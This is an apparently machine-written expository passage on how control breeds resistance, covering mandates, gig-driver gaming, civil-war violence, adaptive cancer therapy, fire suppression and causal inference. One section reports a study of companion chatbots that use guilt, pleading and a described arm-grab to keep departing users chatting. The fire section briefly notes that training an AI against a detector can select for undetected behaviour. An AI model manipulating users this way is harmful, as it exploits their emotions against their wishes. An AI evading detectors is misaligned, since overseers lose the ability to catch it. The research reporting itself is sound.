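Katrin Schmelz and the economist Samuel Bowles asked whether government mandates also have hidden downsides. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked people in Germany whether they would be willing to get vaccinated if it was voluntary and if the government enforced it. Fewer people were willing under enforcement, and the difference was larger among those who distrusted public institutions. Schmelz and Bowles also argued that enforcement could weaken people's influence on each other. Some people will get vaccinated after seeing others choose to, but they learn less about others' convictions when everyone has to comply.

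Schmelz and Bowles later asked Germans about climate policies that would restrict how they heat their homes, eat and travel. Many people who would have voluntarily accepted such limits objected to having them enforced, and on average the aversion to enforcement was stronger than it had been for Covid measures. Schmelz and Bowles warn that mandates could erode the environmental values that support for climate policy depends on.

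How much people object to a limit also depends on which freedom it affects. According to survey figures in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, 81 percent of Swiss residents would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 43 percent would accept a smaller home and 40 percent would give up their car. People who dislike a car ban may want to keep driving, so their answers alone don't show control aversion. Schmelz and Bowles deal with this by comparing a person's attitude to the same behaviour with and without enforcement.

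The surveys have a different weakness because they record only what people expect to do. Since Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found more resistance when nothing was at stake, the surveys may exaggerate how many people would refuse. In July 2021, for example, the French government announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter cafés and board long-distance trains. Large protests followed, but vaccination bookings also jumped within a day, so the policy provoked resistance without reducing vaccination. Its effect on trust in the government, and therefore on the next campaign, is harder to measure.

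### Workers who manage the algorithm

Some companies leave much of their supervision to software, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. In a 2020 review, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin described how employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate, and reward or replace workers. Workers respond by ignoring recommendations, feeding the system misleading data and organising online. Kellogg and her colleagues called this resistance "algoactivism".

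Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson studied resistance to control among drivers for Uber, whose app assigns rides, sets fares and tracks drivers' behavior. Some drivers used online forums to coordinate logging off at the same time. With fewer cars available, the app raised fares, and the drivers logged back on to collect the higher price. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers at one of the city's airports were doing this just before flights landed.

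This kind of resistance depends on the control system itself. To attract drivers to busy places, the app automatically raises fares when it counts too few available cars. Drivers who understood this rule could use it to set their own pay. A human dispatcher might have noticed that the cars were still parked nearby. This is also a case of gaming a measure, since the drivers changed the count of available cars without changing how many cars were there.

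Uber lost some control over its fares, but that doesn't mean its system backfired. The same pricing rule still brings drivers to places with real shortages, and no study has compared the company's overall control with what it would have under a different system. Software can also limit resistance. Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman compared two large work platforms in 2022 and found that workers had the most room to resist before a job began and less at each later stage. One reason is that platforms use customers' ratings to decide what work people can get in future.

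### Chatbots that won't let users go

Software can also put pressure on its users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. The apps' makers earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to chatbots on each of six popular apps. On five of them, 37 percent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics to delay the user, and the share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

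In one experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app, read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds in the chat afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
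|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, described in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than an ordinary farewell, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. The hint made people curious. Other replies made them angry, and angry people wrote more messages without staying significantly longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot had claimed to be holding them by the arm.

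A company that judged these replies by time in the chat would approve of all of them. But the grab, the complaint and the plea also made people significantly more inclined to quit, so over a longer period they could reduce total time on the app. After a 15-minute conversation, the plea adds about 26 seconds, or 3 percent, so total time would fall if it drove away more than about 3 percent of users. The threshold is about 5 percent for the grab and about 8 percent for the hint.

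Nobody has yet observed such a loss. The people who stayed longer and the people who said they might quit were in different experiments, and the second group had only imagined using the app. They had no attachment to the chatbot that might make them tolerate a plea, and intentions to quit poorly predict how many people will. The ordinary farewell was also deliberately less warm in the imagined exchange than in the other experiment.

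The hint kept people longest without increasing their intention to quit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users may not notice such tactics. But participants rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than the ordinary farewell, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation but not minded it enough to leave.

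## When punishment and force create more opponents

When a government uses force against a rebellion, it can drive people to join who would otherwise have stayed out. Some join to avenge a relative's death or the burning of their home. Others join because the government attacks people regardless of what they have done, so staying at home no longer keeps them safe.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas made the second argument in his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. Rebels usually struggle to recruit because sympathisers can let others risk death. Selective force, which targets people for what they have done, gives sympathisers another reason to stay out. Indiscriminate force falls on a whole group or area, so staying out offers less protection. Joining may even be safer if the rebels can offer weapons, warnings and hiding places. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher wrote that people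 may rebel "not in spite of the risk but in order to better manage it".

Suppose a villager who joins the rebels loses 5 units from time away from his farm, and another 100 if the army punishes him. He also gets angrier as innocent people suffer, so each percentage point of risk to those who don't join makes joining one unit more appealing.

| Army's policy | Risk of punishment if he stays out | Risk if he joins | Appeal of joining | Expected cost of joining | Decision |
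|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No force | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 | Stays out |
| Selective force | 1% | 20% | 1 | 24 | Stays out |
| Indiscriminate force | 15% | 20% | 15 | 10 | Joins |

Rebels face the same 20 percent risk under selective and indiscriminate force, so only the treatment of bystanders changes a person's decision about whether to rebel. If the army doubled every risk, selective force would deter him more strongly, and indiscriminate force would give him a stronger reason to rebel. With these numbers, extra force deters people only if rebels are more than twice as likely as bystanders to suffer it.

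Rebels sometimes exploit this by attacking from areas they don't yet control, hoping that the army's reprisals will drive the inhabitants over to their side.

### How force can suppress a rebellion

Force also makes rebellion harder to sustain. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, describes how shelling and forced resettlement can empty the countryside, leaving rebels without food, taxes or places to hide. In one South Vietnamese province, a member of the communist Viet Cong insurgency said that people hated the Americans but were also frightened, so they moved to government-run camps. The insurgents lost ground there despite the strong resentment.

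When a government uses less force, people may turn against the rebels for drawing fire onto their villages. In Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique, villagers formed their own defence groups to keep insurgents out. A rebel group that depends on such villages may have to stop attacking from them.

Force reduces opposition overall only if it deters or disables more opponents than it creates. Interviews with rebels can't show whether it does, because they leave out everyone who thought about joining and decided against it. Counts of rebel groups can also mislead. After German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. According to the historian Alexander Hill, whose work Lyall cites, the number rose because large bands had become too dangerous and had split up. Hill concluded that German repression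 held down partisan violence in the region until autumn 1943.

### Bombing in Vietnam and shelling in Chechnya

Armies usually strike where they expect trouble, so researchers look for places that escaped attack by accident. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found such places in South Vietnam, where United States planners used a security score to help allocate bombing missions. A computer program combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score from 1 to 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Planners therefore saw a 3 for a hamlet at 3.49 and a 4 for one at 3.51, though the two were almost the same. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were significantly more likely to be hit.

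The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

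These effects are large, since on average only 38 percent of the villages in the sample had a guerrilla squad. In a 1969 pilot, the computer produced scores but nobody distributed them, and hamlets just below a threshold fared no differently from those just above it. This makes it more likely that the bombing caused the later differences.

The bombing also made further bombing more likely, because it worsened security and so lowered a hamlet's next quarterly score. Viet Cong activity therefore stayed higher, according to VoxEU's summary of the research, *Nation building through foreign intervention*.

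These results apply best to hamlets where rounding the score could decide whether they were bombed, and less to places that planners would have bombed at any score. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of a military boundary, where the US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side and the Marines placed soldiers in villages and supported development projects on the other. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of both the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed.

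Lyall found the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. One Russian base carried out 71 percent of them under a doctrine of firing at random times without evidence of enemy movement. Most of the other strikes came from a base where soldiers fired while drunk or by accident. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled, and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike.

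| | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled Chechen villages than in those that were not shelled, a reduction of 24 percent. This is surprising because local custom called for quick revenge, so one would expect shelling to backfire there. Lyall stressed that he was not recommending the practice, which is a war crime.

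A writer on Duck of Minerva doubted that the Russian firing pattern was random. If officers had tended to shell villages after unusually violent months, attacks might have declined anyway. Lyall reduced this problem by pairing villages with similar numbers of earlier attacks, but he acknowledged that officers may have known things about particular villages that were not in his data.

### Does selectivity decide the outcome?

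According to Siroky and Dzutsati, scholars and strategists generally agree that selective force works better than indiscriminate force. But selectivity can't explain why the results in Vietnam and Chechnya differed, because the bombing in Vietnam and the shelling in Chechnya were both indiscriminate. A better test is a conflict in which one army used similar punishments both selectively and indiscriminately.

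During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the Israeli army demolished some houses as punishment and others as a precaution. The punitive demolitions targeted the homes of suicide bombers and of people suspected or convicted of involvement in attacks. The precautionary ones cleared land near borders, settlements and roads, regardless of what the owners had done.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, examined how many suicide attackers came from each district in the month after house demolitions. After adjusting for lasting differences between districts and changes from year to year, they found that each extra punitive demolition was associated with about 6 percent fewer attackers, and each extra precautionary one with about 5 percent more. Without these adjustments, districts with more punitive demolitions also produced more attackers, which people sometimes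 cite as proof that punitive demolitions backfire.

The study's headline figures look less balanced, with a fall of 11.7 percent for punitive demolitions and a rise of 48.7 percent for precautionary ones. Each figure is the effect of increasing demolitions by one standard deviation, a measure of how much their number usually varied. One standard deviation was about two houses for punitive demolitions and eight for precautionary ones, which explains most of the gap.

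The evidence on precautionary demolitions is fragile. It covers only March 2004 to December 2005, and Palestinian groups sent just 28 suicide attackers in all of 2004 and 2005. The effect is also statistically significant only at the district level, and only when the analysis excludes Rafah, where the army demolished hundreds of houses along the Egyptian border. Both results concern suicide attacks alone, so they can't show whether armed groups switched to other methods.

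Punitive demolitions are also an odd example of selective force, since they make a whole family homeless for what one member did. Human rights organisations have challenged them in court for punishing innocent people. Freedman and Klor (2023), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, suggest that the population's view of the punishment matters. They used 25 opinion polls with about 30,000 Palestinian respondents, and treated support for the Fatah party and for negotiations with Israel as signs of moderation. Punitive demolitions did not make opinion more radical, but precautionary ones did, and attacks then increased in the districts where this had happened.

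This supports the idea that indiscriminate force creates opponents by turning civilians against whoever uses it. However, the calculation assumes that precautionary demolitions lead to attacks only by changing public opinion, although they may also provoke armed groups directly. Freedman and Klor also used the earlier study's demolition records, so their results do not independently confirm its findings.

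Israeli curfews, which confine everyone, were followed by more suicide attacks, as Kalyvas's argument predicts. Targeted killings of individual militants fit the argument less well, because they had no consistent effect in either direction. Benmelech and colleagues point out that these operations sometimes killed bystanders and that armed groups made a special effort to retaliate. Force aimed at individuals can therefore still provoke a reaction.

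### Time, distance and the rebels' strength

The studies cover different periods, and force may suppress opposition before it creates any. The effect of punitive demolitions was clear after one month but then faded towards zero. Lyall's results cover 90 days, and he warned against using them to draw conclusions about who wins wars. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) makes a similar point about research on Chechnya in general, where the evidence of reduced violence is limited to the targeted places and the short term.

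Delay alone probably doesn't explain Lyall's result, though. The chance of a first attack was highest in the first two weeks and then declined, but it should have risen if anger in the shelled villages had built up slowly. In Afghanistan, by contrast, Luke Condra and his colleagues found that civilian deaths caused by government and allied forces were associated with more insurgent violence over a period of six weeks to six months. They found no such link in Iraq.

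Violence may also move elsewhere, as tuberculosis may have done around the British badger culls. Lyall checked villages within five kilometres of those the Russians had shelled. Attacks fell by about 7 percent there and by about 6 percent near villages the Russians had not shelled, so he found no sign that rebels had moved nearby. But his figures don't include attacks outside Chechnya, such as the seizure of a Moscow theatre in 2002 or of a school in Beslan in 2004. In Vietnam, Dell and Querubin found little effect on nearby villages, and any effect tended to be in the same direction as in the bombed villages.

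Both studies would also miss anger that spread across a whole country. If news of shelling made all Chechens equally hostile to Russia, attacks would increase by the same amount in shelled and unshelled villages, and comparing the villages would not reveal the increase. The total effect could therefore be worse for the government than either study suggests, or better if fear spread in the same way.

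The most plausible reason for the different results is that the Viet Cong were stronger than the Chechen rebels. Russia kept nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, a territory about the size of New Jersey. The Chechen rebels started with 10,000 to 12,000 fighters and had 500 to 750 left by 2005. They were probably too weak to protect villagers or make use of new recruits, so joining them offered little safety. The Viet Cong had a working political organisation in many villages and support from North Vietnam, so an angry villager could join a group with a realistic chance of winning.

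Lyall also expects rebels to hold back more if they depend on the local population than if they have outside support or live by looting. This explanation fits both wars, but they differed in many other ways, and two cases can't show which difference mattered.

### Is moderate repression the worst?

Many scholars have argued that dissent rises and then falls as repression increases, forming an inverted U. On this view, moderate repression provokes the most opposition because it makes people angry but leaves them able to organise. Low minimums did worse than high ones in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment for a similar reason.

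A small model shows how this could happen. Let F be the amount of force, from 0 to 100. Suppose that 10 + F people are willing to oppose the government, and that a share 1 − F/100 of them are able to act. Active opposition is then

(10 + F)(1 − F/100).

With no force, 10 people actively oppose the government. The number peaks at about 30 when F is 45 and doesn't fall below 10 until F exceeds 90. A government at the peak would therefore have to double its force just to bring opposition back to 10, and would see opposition fall throughout the increase.

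The evidence that political violence peaks under moderate repression is weaker than the logic behind the idea. In the 1980s the political scientist Edward Muller compared countries and found the most deaths from political violence under moderately repressive governments. Later researchers found more civil wars in countries between democracy and dictatorship. But James Vreeland showed in 2008 that a widely used scale of democracy partly reflected whether a country's politics were already violent. When he removed that part, the link between these governments and civil war disappeared. Comparisons between countries also can't show what would happen if one government became more repressive.

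The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya don't fit the curve if force is measured by the quantity of explosives. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, and bombing still strengthened the insurgents. In Lyall's study, the Russians shelled each place they targeted about twice on average over more than five years, and rebel attacks fell. Within Chechnya, Lyall found little evidence that the number of people killed or buildings destroyed affected the rebels' response, though he had few cases.

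The shelling was only part of Russian repression, however. Soldiers also surrounded and searched villages, and about 5,000 people disappeared during the war. The inverted U may still hold if severe repression means repression that leaves opponents unable to organise, as when Freedman and Klor say that moving whole populations could make retaliation impossible. But the theory is then hard to test, because if force fails, a supporter can always reply that the government did not use enough.

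Severe repression may also hide opposition without reducing it. In the model, when F is 90, 100 people are willing to act but only 10 are able to. If the government suddenly lost the ability to use force and people stayed angry for a while, active opposition would jump from 10 to 100. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953. Protest on that scale did not return until 1989, when it had become clear that Soviet troops would not intervene again, and the East German government fell within weeks.

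## Control that selects for what survives it

Pressure can make a population of cancer cells or insects resistant, even though they don't decide to resist as villagers do when they join the rebels in a civil war. In a process called selection, a drug or pesticide kills the vulnerable individuals, and the few that can withstand it multiply. These survivors grow rapidly because they no longer have to share food and space with those the treatment killed, which biologists call competitive release.

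### A tumour with one resistant cell

Imagine a tumour in tissue with room for 100 cells. A drug can kill 99 of them, and one is resistant. (Each could stand for a million cells, so fractions make sense.) If N is the total number of cells, both kinds grow each month by the fraction

1 − N/100.

Cells therefore almost double in number in a month when the tissue is nearly empty, and stop multiplying when it is full. Full dosing kills every sensitive cell at the start. Each partial dose kills half of the sensitive cells, and doses are three months apart. The table shows the number of cells just before each new partial dose would be due.

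| Month | Full dosing: sensitive | Full dosing: resistant | Partial dosing: sensitive | Partial dosing: resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 98 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 47 | 96 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 14 |
| 18 | 0 | 100 | 61 | 39 |

After three months, full dosing looks far better than partial dosing, with 8 cells instead of 100. After nine months, the fully dosed tumour has grown back and the drug no longer works on it, while the partially dosed tumour is still more than 90 percent sensitive. The resistant cell could hardly grow before treatment because the tissue was full, and full dosing made room for it by killing the sensitive cells.

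Partial dosing only delays the takeover by resistant cells, and the patient has to live with a large tumour in the meantime. Each dose halves the sensitive cells and spares the resistant ones, so the ratio of resistant to sensitive cells doubles every time. By month 21 most of the cells are resistant. Measuring the tumour only before each dose would miss this, because it always has about 100 cells at that point. The change is easier to see in how far each dose shrinks the tumour, which is to 51 cells at month 3 but only to 70 at month 18.

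The outcome improves if resistance makes a cell a weaker competitor. If each sensitive cell hinders resistant cells as much as 1.5 resistant cells would, easing the pressure reduces resistance. The number of resistant cells then falls whenever there are more than about 66 sensitive cells, and it drops by roughly a third over each three-month cycle.

### Stopping treatment while it still works

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate and continue until the tumour grows again. In 2009 Robert Gatenby, a researcher at the Moffitt Cancer Center, argued for a different strategy. He and his colleagues accept that some cells will become resistant, because tumours can develop resistance in many ways, and attempts to block particular ones have achieved little. But resistant cells harm the patient only if they multiply, which doctors may be able to prevent.

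Their method, adaptive therapy, relies on resistance being a disadvantage when the drug is absent. A cell that survives by pumping the drug out through its membrane uses energy to build and run the pumps, and without the drug that energy is wasted. If doctors stop treatment while many sensitive cells are left, those cells should outgrow the resistant ones, and the drug should work again next time.

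The team first tried this in men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite treatment to lower their testosterone. The drug, abiraterone, blocks an enzyme that some tumour cells use to make their own testosterone. The team's mathematical model also included cells that depend on testosterone from neighbouring cells, and cells that need none. Abiraterone harms the first two kinds and frees the third from competition.

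Doctors followed a rule based on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of cancer. They gave abiraterone until a man's PSA fell below half its pretreatment level, then stopped. When his PSA climbed back to the pretreatment level, they started again. They tested the men's blood every four to six weeks and did scans every twelve.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, reported that 10 of the first 11 men still had stable disease on their scans. A full cycle took from three months to more than a year, so no fixed timetable would have suited everyone. The men had received an average of 47 percent of the standard dose, with a range of 21 to 87 percent.

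*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who had taken abiraterone continuously at the same hospital.

| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous therapy (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
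| Still alive when the study reported | 7 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46 percent of their time in the trial off abiraterone. Four were still going through stable cycles after 53 to 70 months.

### How far to trust the comparison

These differences are large, but nobody assigned the men to the two groups at random. The researchers searched hospital records for the comparison group, choosing patients who met the trial's requirements but had opted for standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the 2017 report left out three blood measures that help to predict how patients on abiraterone will do. The adaptive group might have been healthier to begin with. He also criticised a second comparison, with 546 men in an earlier trial, because the adaptive group included only men who had already responded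 well to abiraterone, while the earlier trial had enrolled men before they took any.

The 2022 report answers part of this. The two groups were similar in age, PSA and tumour grade, and all the men in both had responded to the drug. The comparison group also did about as well as patients in other recent research. However, the report's table of patient characteristics doesn't include the blood measures Mistry named.

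The definition of progression also favoured adaptive therapy. If a man's cancer grew during a break, doctors restarted abiraterone and he could stay in the trial. They counted the treatment as having failed only if his cancer grew or his general health declined while he was taking the drug. Men on continuous treatment had no breaks in which growth could go uncounted. This definition can't explain the longer survival, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain because the trial had so few patients. The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 59 percent, and the data are compatible with anything from 17 to 80 percent.

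Breaks in treatment may not help on their own. In an earlier trial, men whose prostate cancer still responded to hormone treatment received it either continuously or with breaks, and after a median follow-up of almost ten years neither approach had proved better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the trial's design. The men began with eight months of continuous treatment, and doctors allowed a break only if PSA had fallen to a very low level. According to the team's simulations, few sensitive cells were left by then to compete with the resistant ones. This explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after the result was known and based it on their own model.

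Randomised trials should settle more of this. ANZadapt, run by ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, compares adaptive with continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. ANZUP's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists it as recruiting that year, and the trial's page, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, now lists it as in follow-up. The plan was to enrol 168 men, half of them in Australia and New Zealand, and to complete the main measurements in November 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*. The trial has not yet reported results.

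The British trial ACTOv applies the idea to ovarian cancer that has come back. It adjusts the dose of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin to a different blood marker, CA125, and aims to enrol 80 women. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gives 30 November 2026 as the planned end of recruitment. Until such trials have results, Mistry's advice to keep patients who aren't in a trial on continuous treatment seems right.

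### When holding back is a mistake

Adaptive therapy does not try to kill every cancer cell, which makes sense only if some cells would survive any dose. This is the first condition set out in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026). Without its one resistant cell, the tumour in the example would disappear after a single full dose. Partial dosing would instead keep 50 to 100 cells alive and dividing, and any of them might produce a resistant descendant.

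A second drug can make it possible to eliminate a tumour even when the first one fails. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Unveil New Treatment Strategy That Could Outsmart Cancer* (2026) describes a mathematical study led by Robert Noble, who recommends switching drugs while the tumour is still shrinking. Suppose one cell in a million can resist the second drug. If 1,000 cells survive the first, the chance that any of them can also resist the second is only about 0.1 percent. If doctors wait until the tumour has regrown to a billion cells, about 1,000 cells will be able to resist it. Noble's models predict that two drugs would probably cure only fairly small tumours, even with perfect timing, though three or more might eliminate larger ones. Three small clinical trials are testing the approach.

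Adaptive therapy also requires sensitive and resistant cells to compete for the same space and resources. If they grow in separate parts of the body, keeping the sensitive cells alive doesn't hold back the resistant ones. The mouse study *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* names two further limits in its title: how growth depends on crowding, and how readily the cells evolve.

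The third condition is that the drug must not turn sensitive cells into tolerant ones, unless those cells quickly become sensitive again during breaks. If tolerance lasts, the cells that doctors deliberately spared may make the tumour untreatable, and each round of treatment makes more of them tolerant. Wu and colleagues therefore want doctors to check in each patient whether competition is holding resistance down, and to reconsider the strategy if it isn't.

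Doctors can't answer that question from PSA alone because it measures the whole tumour. Fragments of tumour DNA in the blood can also show which kinds of cell are present. In advanced colorectal cancer, the CHRONOS study used them to identify patients whose resistant cells had disappeared during a break from treatment, which meant the original type of drug could work again. Two melanoma trials are now using tumour DNA to guide adaptive therapy.

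### Putting out the mild fires

Control can also select for what survives it when there is no living opponent. In many countries, fire services try to put out every wildfire. They extinguish mild fires easily but may be unable to stop a fire in extreme heat and wind, so the fires that still burn are mostly severe. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024), Kreider, Higuera and colleagues call this the suppression bias and compare it to the overuse of antibiotics. Similarly, training an AI against a detector can select for behaviour that the detector misses.

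Fires don't reproduce, so this is selection without competitive release. Instead, dead wood and undergrowth that a mild fire would have burned build up as fuel and make later fires harder to put out. Kreider and colleagues treat this as a separate effect, the suppression paradox. It takes years to develop, whereas the bias appears at once.

Hardly any landscape is free of firefighting, so researchers have little to compare managed forests with. Kreider and colleagues instead simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and changed only how firefighters responded. With maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with none. Maximum suppression raised average severity as much as 102 years of drying from climate change would have. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area under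 maximum suppression, compared with 4 percent without suppression.

The direction of this result follows almost automatically from the assumption that mild fires are easier to put out. The simulation adds an estimate of the effect's size. Putting out mild fires can raise the share of burned area that burns severely without increasing the severely burned area itself. Suppose nine mild fires burn 100 hectares each, none of it severely, and one extreme fire burns 1,000 hectares, half of it severely. About 26 percent of the total area then burns severely. If firefighters put out all the mild fires, the share rises to 50 percent, but the severely burned area is still 500 hectares.

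Whether suppression backfires therefore depends on what a fire service wants to control. In the simulation, suppression still reduced the total area burned. Another simulation, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found reductions of up to about 89 percent with strong, active firefighting in a Mediterranean landscape. Suppression works, at least for now, for a service that wants less fire, but not for one that wants the remaining fires to be mild. The reduction may also shrink over time, because burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression as the simulated climate dried, compared with every 39 years without suppression.

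*Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes a wider pattern of this kind in ecology. An agency reduces the natural variation in a forest or river, often with early success, but the system then becomes less able to absorb shocks. When the system behaves unexpectedly, the agency responds with more control. Holling and Meffe blamed the belief that problems in nature are "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple" and that effects are proportional to their causes.

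Fire suppression could escalate in this way through public opinion. Kreider and colleagues point out that people who experience only extreme fires are less likely to see value in mild ones or to support letting them burn. Firefighters would then put out more of the mild fires, and a larger share of the fires people experience would be extreme.

Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to preserve the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. For fire, this could mean letting mild fires burn where it is safe and concentrating suppression on the more intense ones that crews can still stop. When Kreider and colleagues simulated such a policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 17 percent smaller on average than with no suppression. As in adaptive therapy, the controller tolerates some of what it could easily remove because removing it would leave something worse.

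The rule doesn't suit every problem. Smallpox infected only people, and vaccination campaigns had eliminated it from the wild by the end of the 1970s. Nothing was left to evolve resistance, so tolerating a few mild cases would have been a terrible policy. Fire services can't eliminate wildfires in the same way, because lightning will start new ones however many they put out.

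## Finding out whether one's own pressure caused the resistance

An agent that meets growing resistance may have caused it, or the problem may have been getting worse anyway. The agent can seldom tell which from its own records, because it chose where and when to apply pressure. As with wolf control, pressure and trouble can rise together even when the pressure works. A writer on Econlib gives the example of a neighbour who has turned up his thermostat ten times in the past month. One would guess that it was winter and that his house was cold, even though each turn made the house warmer.

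### Two mistakes from accurate records

Suppose four districts would each have between 20 and 50 attacks a month without patrols, and each patrol prevents one attack. Two commanders forecast the attacks correctly. The cautious one sends each district enough patrols to prevent half of its attacks above 20, and the thorough one sends enough to prevent all the attacks above 20.

| District | Attacks without patrols | Cautious: patrols | Cautious: attacks | Thorough: patrols | Thorough: attacks |
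|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 20 |

The cautious commander's records show one more attack for each extra patrol, so the patrols seem to backfire. The thorough commander's records show the same number of attacks everywhere, so the patrols seem useless. But if he withdrew them, attacks in district D would rise from 20 to 50.

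The cautious commander's figures would be unchanged if every district had started with 20 attacks and each patrol had provoked one more attack. If every district had started with 20 and patrols had no effect, the thorough commander's figures would be unchanged too. Only the second column can distinguish between these explanations, and nobody can observe it once the patrols have gone out.

Economists call the thorough commander's problem Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who praised the Federal Reserve in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) for keeping prices stable since the late 1980s. When a central bank offsets every disturbance to prices, its actions show no correlation with inflation, and an observer may conclude that it has no influence on prices.

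The economist Nick Rowe explained both mistakes with a car on a hilly road, in a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes. If the driver adjusts the accelerator correctly for each hill, the pedal's position does not correlate with the car's speed. If he underestimates the hills, he presses harder on the way up but not hard enough. The car then slows whenever he presses harder, as if the pedal were a brake.

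More observational data would not help an agent find out whether its own pressure caused the resistance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller holding a variable steady against random disturbances. The controller's output directly affected the variable, but the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbances, which the controller could not sense, was −0.999. Longer runs and different settings gave the same pattern. Many methods for finding causes in observational data assume that a cause and its effect will be correlated, and good control removes that correlation.

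An agent can learn more about the effects of its control when that control includes small random errors. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi models a house whose owner sets the heating or cooling each morning according to the temperature outside, with some random error. A standard regression that includes both the outside temperature and the setting recovers the true effect of each. Similarly, suppose two districts would each have had 40 attacks without patrols, but clerical errors sent 18 patrols to one and 22 to the other. The districts would then have 22 and 18 attacks respectively, and the difference would correctly show that each patrol prevents one attack.

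An agent has an advantage over an outside observer because it can record what it expected before it acted. But the method fails if the agent also reacts to things it doesn't record. If an officer added four patrols because of an unrecorded rumour, the district with 22 patrols may have been more dangerous from the start. Even a small omission can hide a strong relationship. In Kennaway's simulation, the controlled variable was exactly the sum of the output and the disturbances, but when a tenth of the variation in the disturbances went unmeasured, the correlation between the measurable part of that sum and the controlled variable fell from 1 to 0.13.

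### Four warning signs

Even an agent that has never experimented should suspect that its own pressure is causing the resistance when it sees certain signs. One is that it needs more and more effort to get the same result, as happened when the heater and the air conditioner worked against each other in the same room. But outside conditions can also cause this. A furnace burns more oil each week to keep a house at 20 degrees as winter sets in. The sign is more worrying if the agent can measure the outside conditions and finds that they haven't changed.

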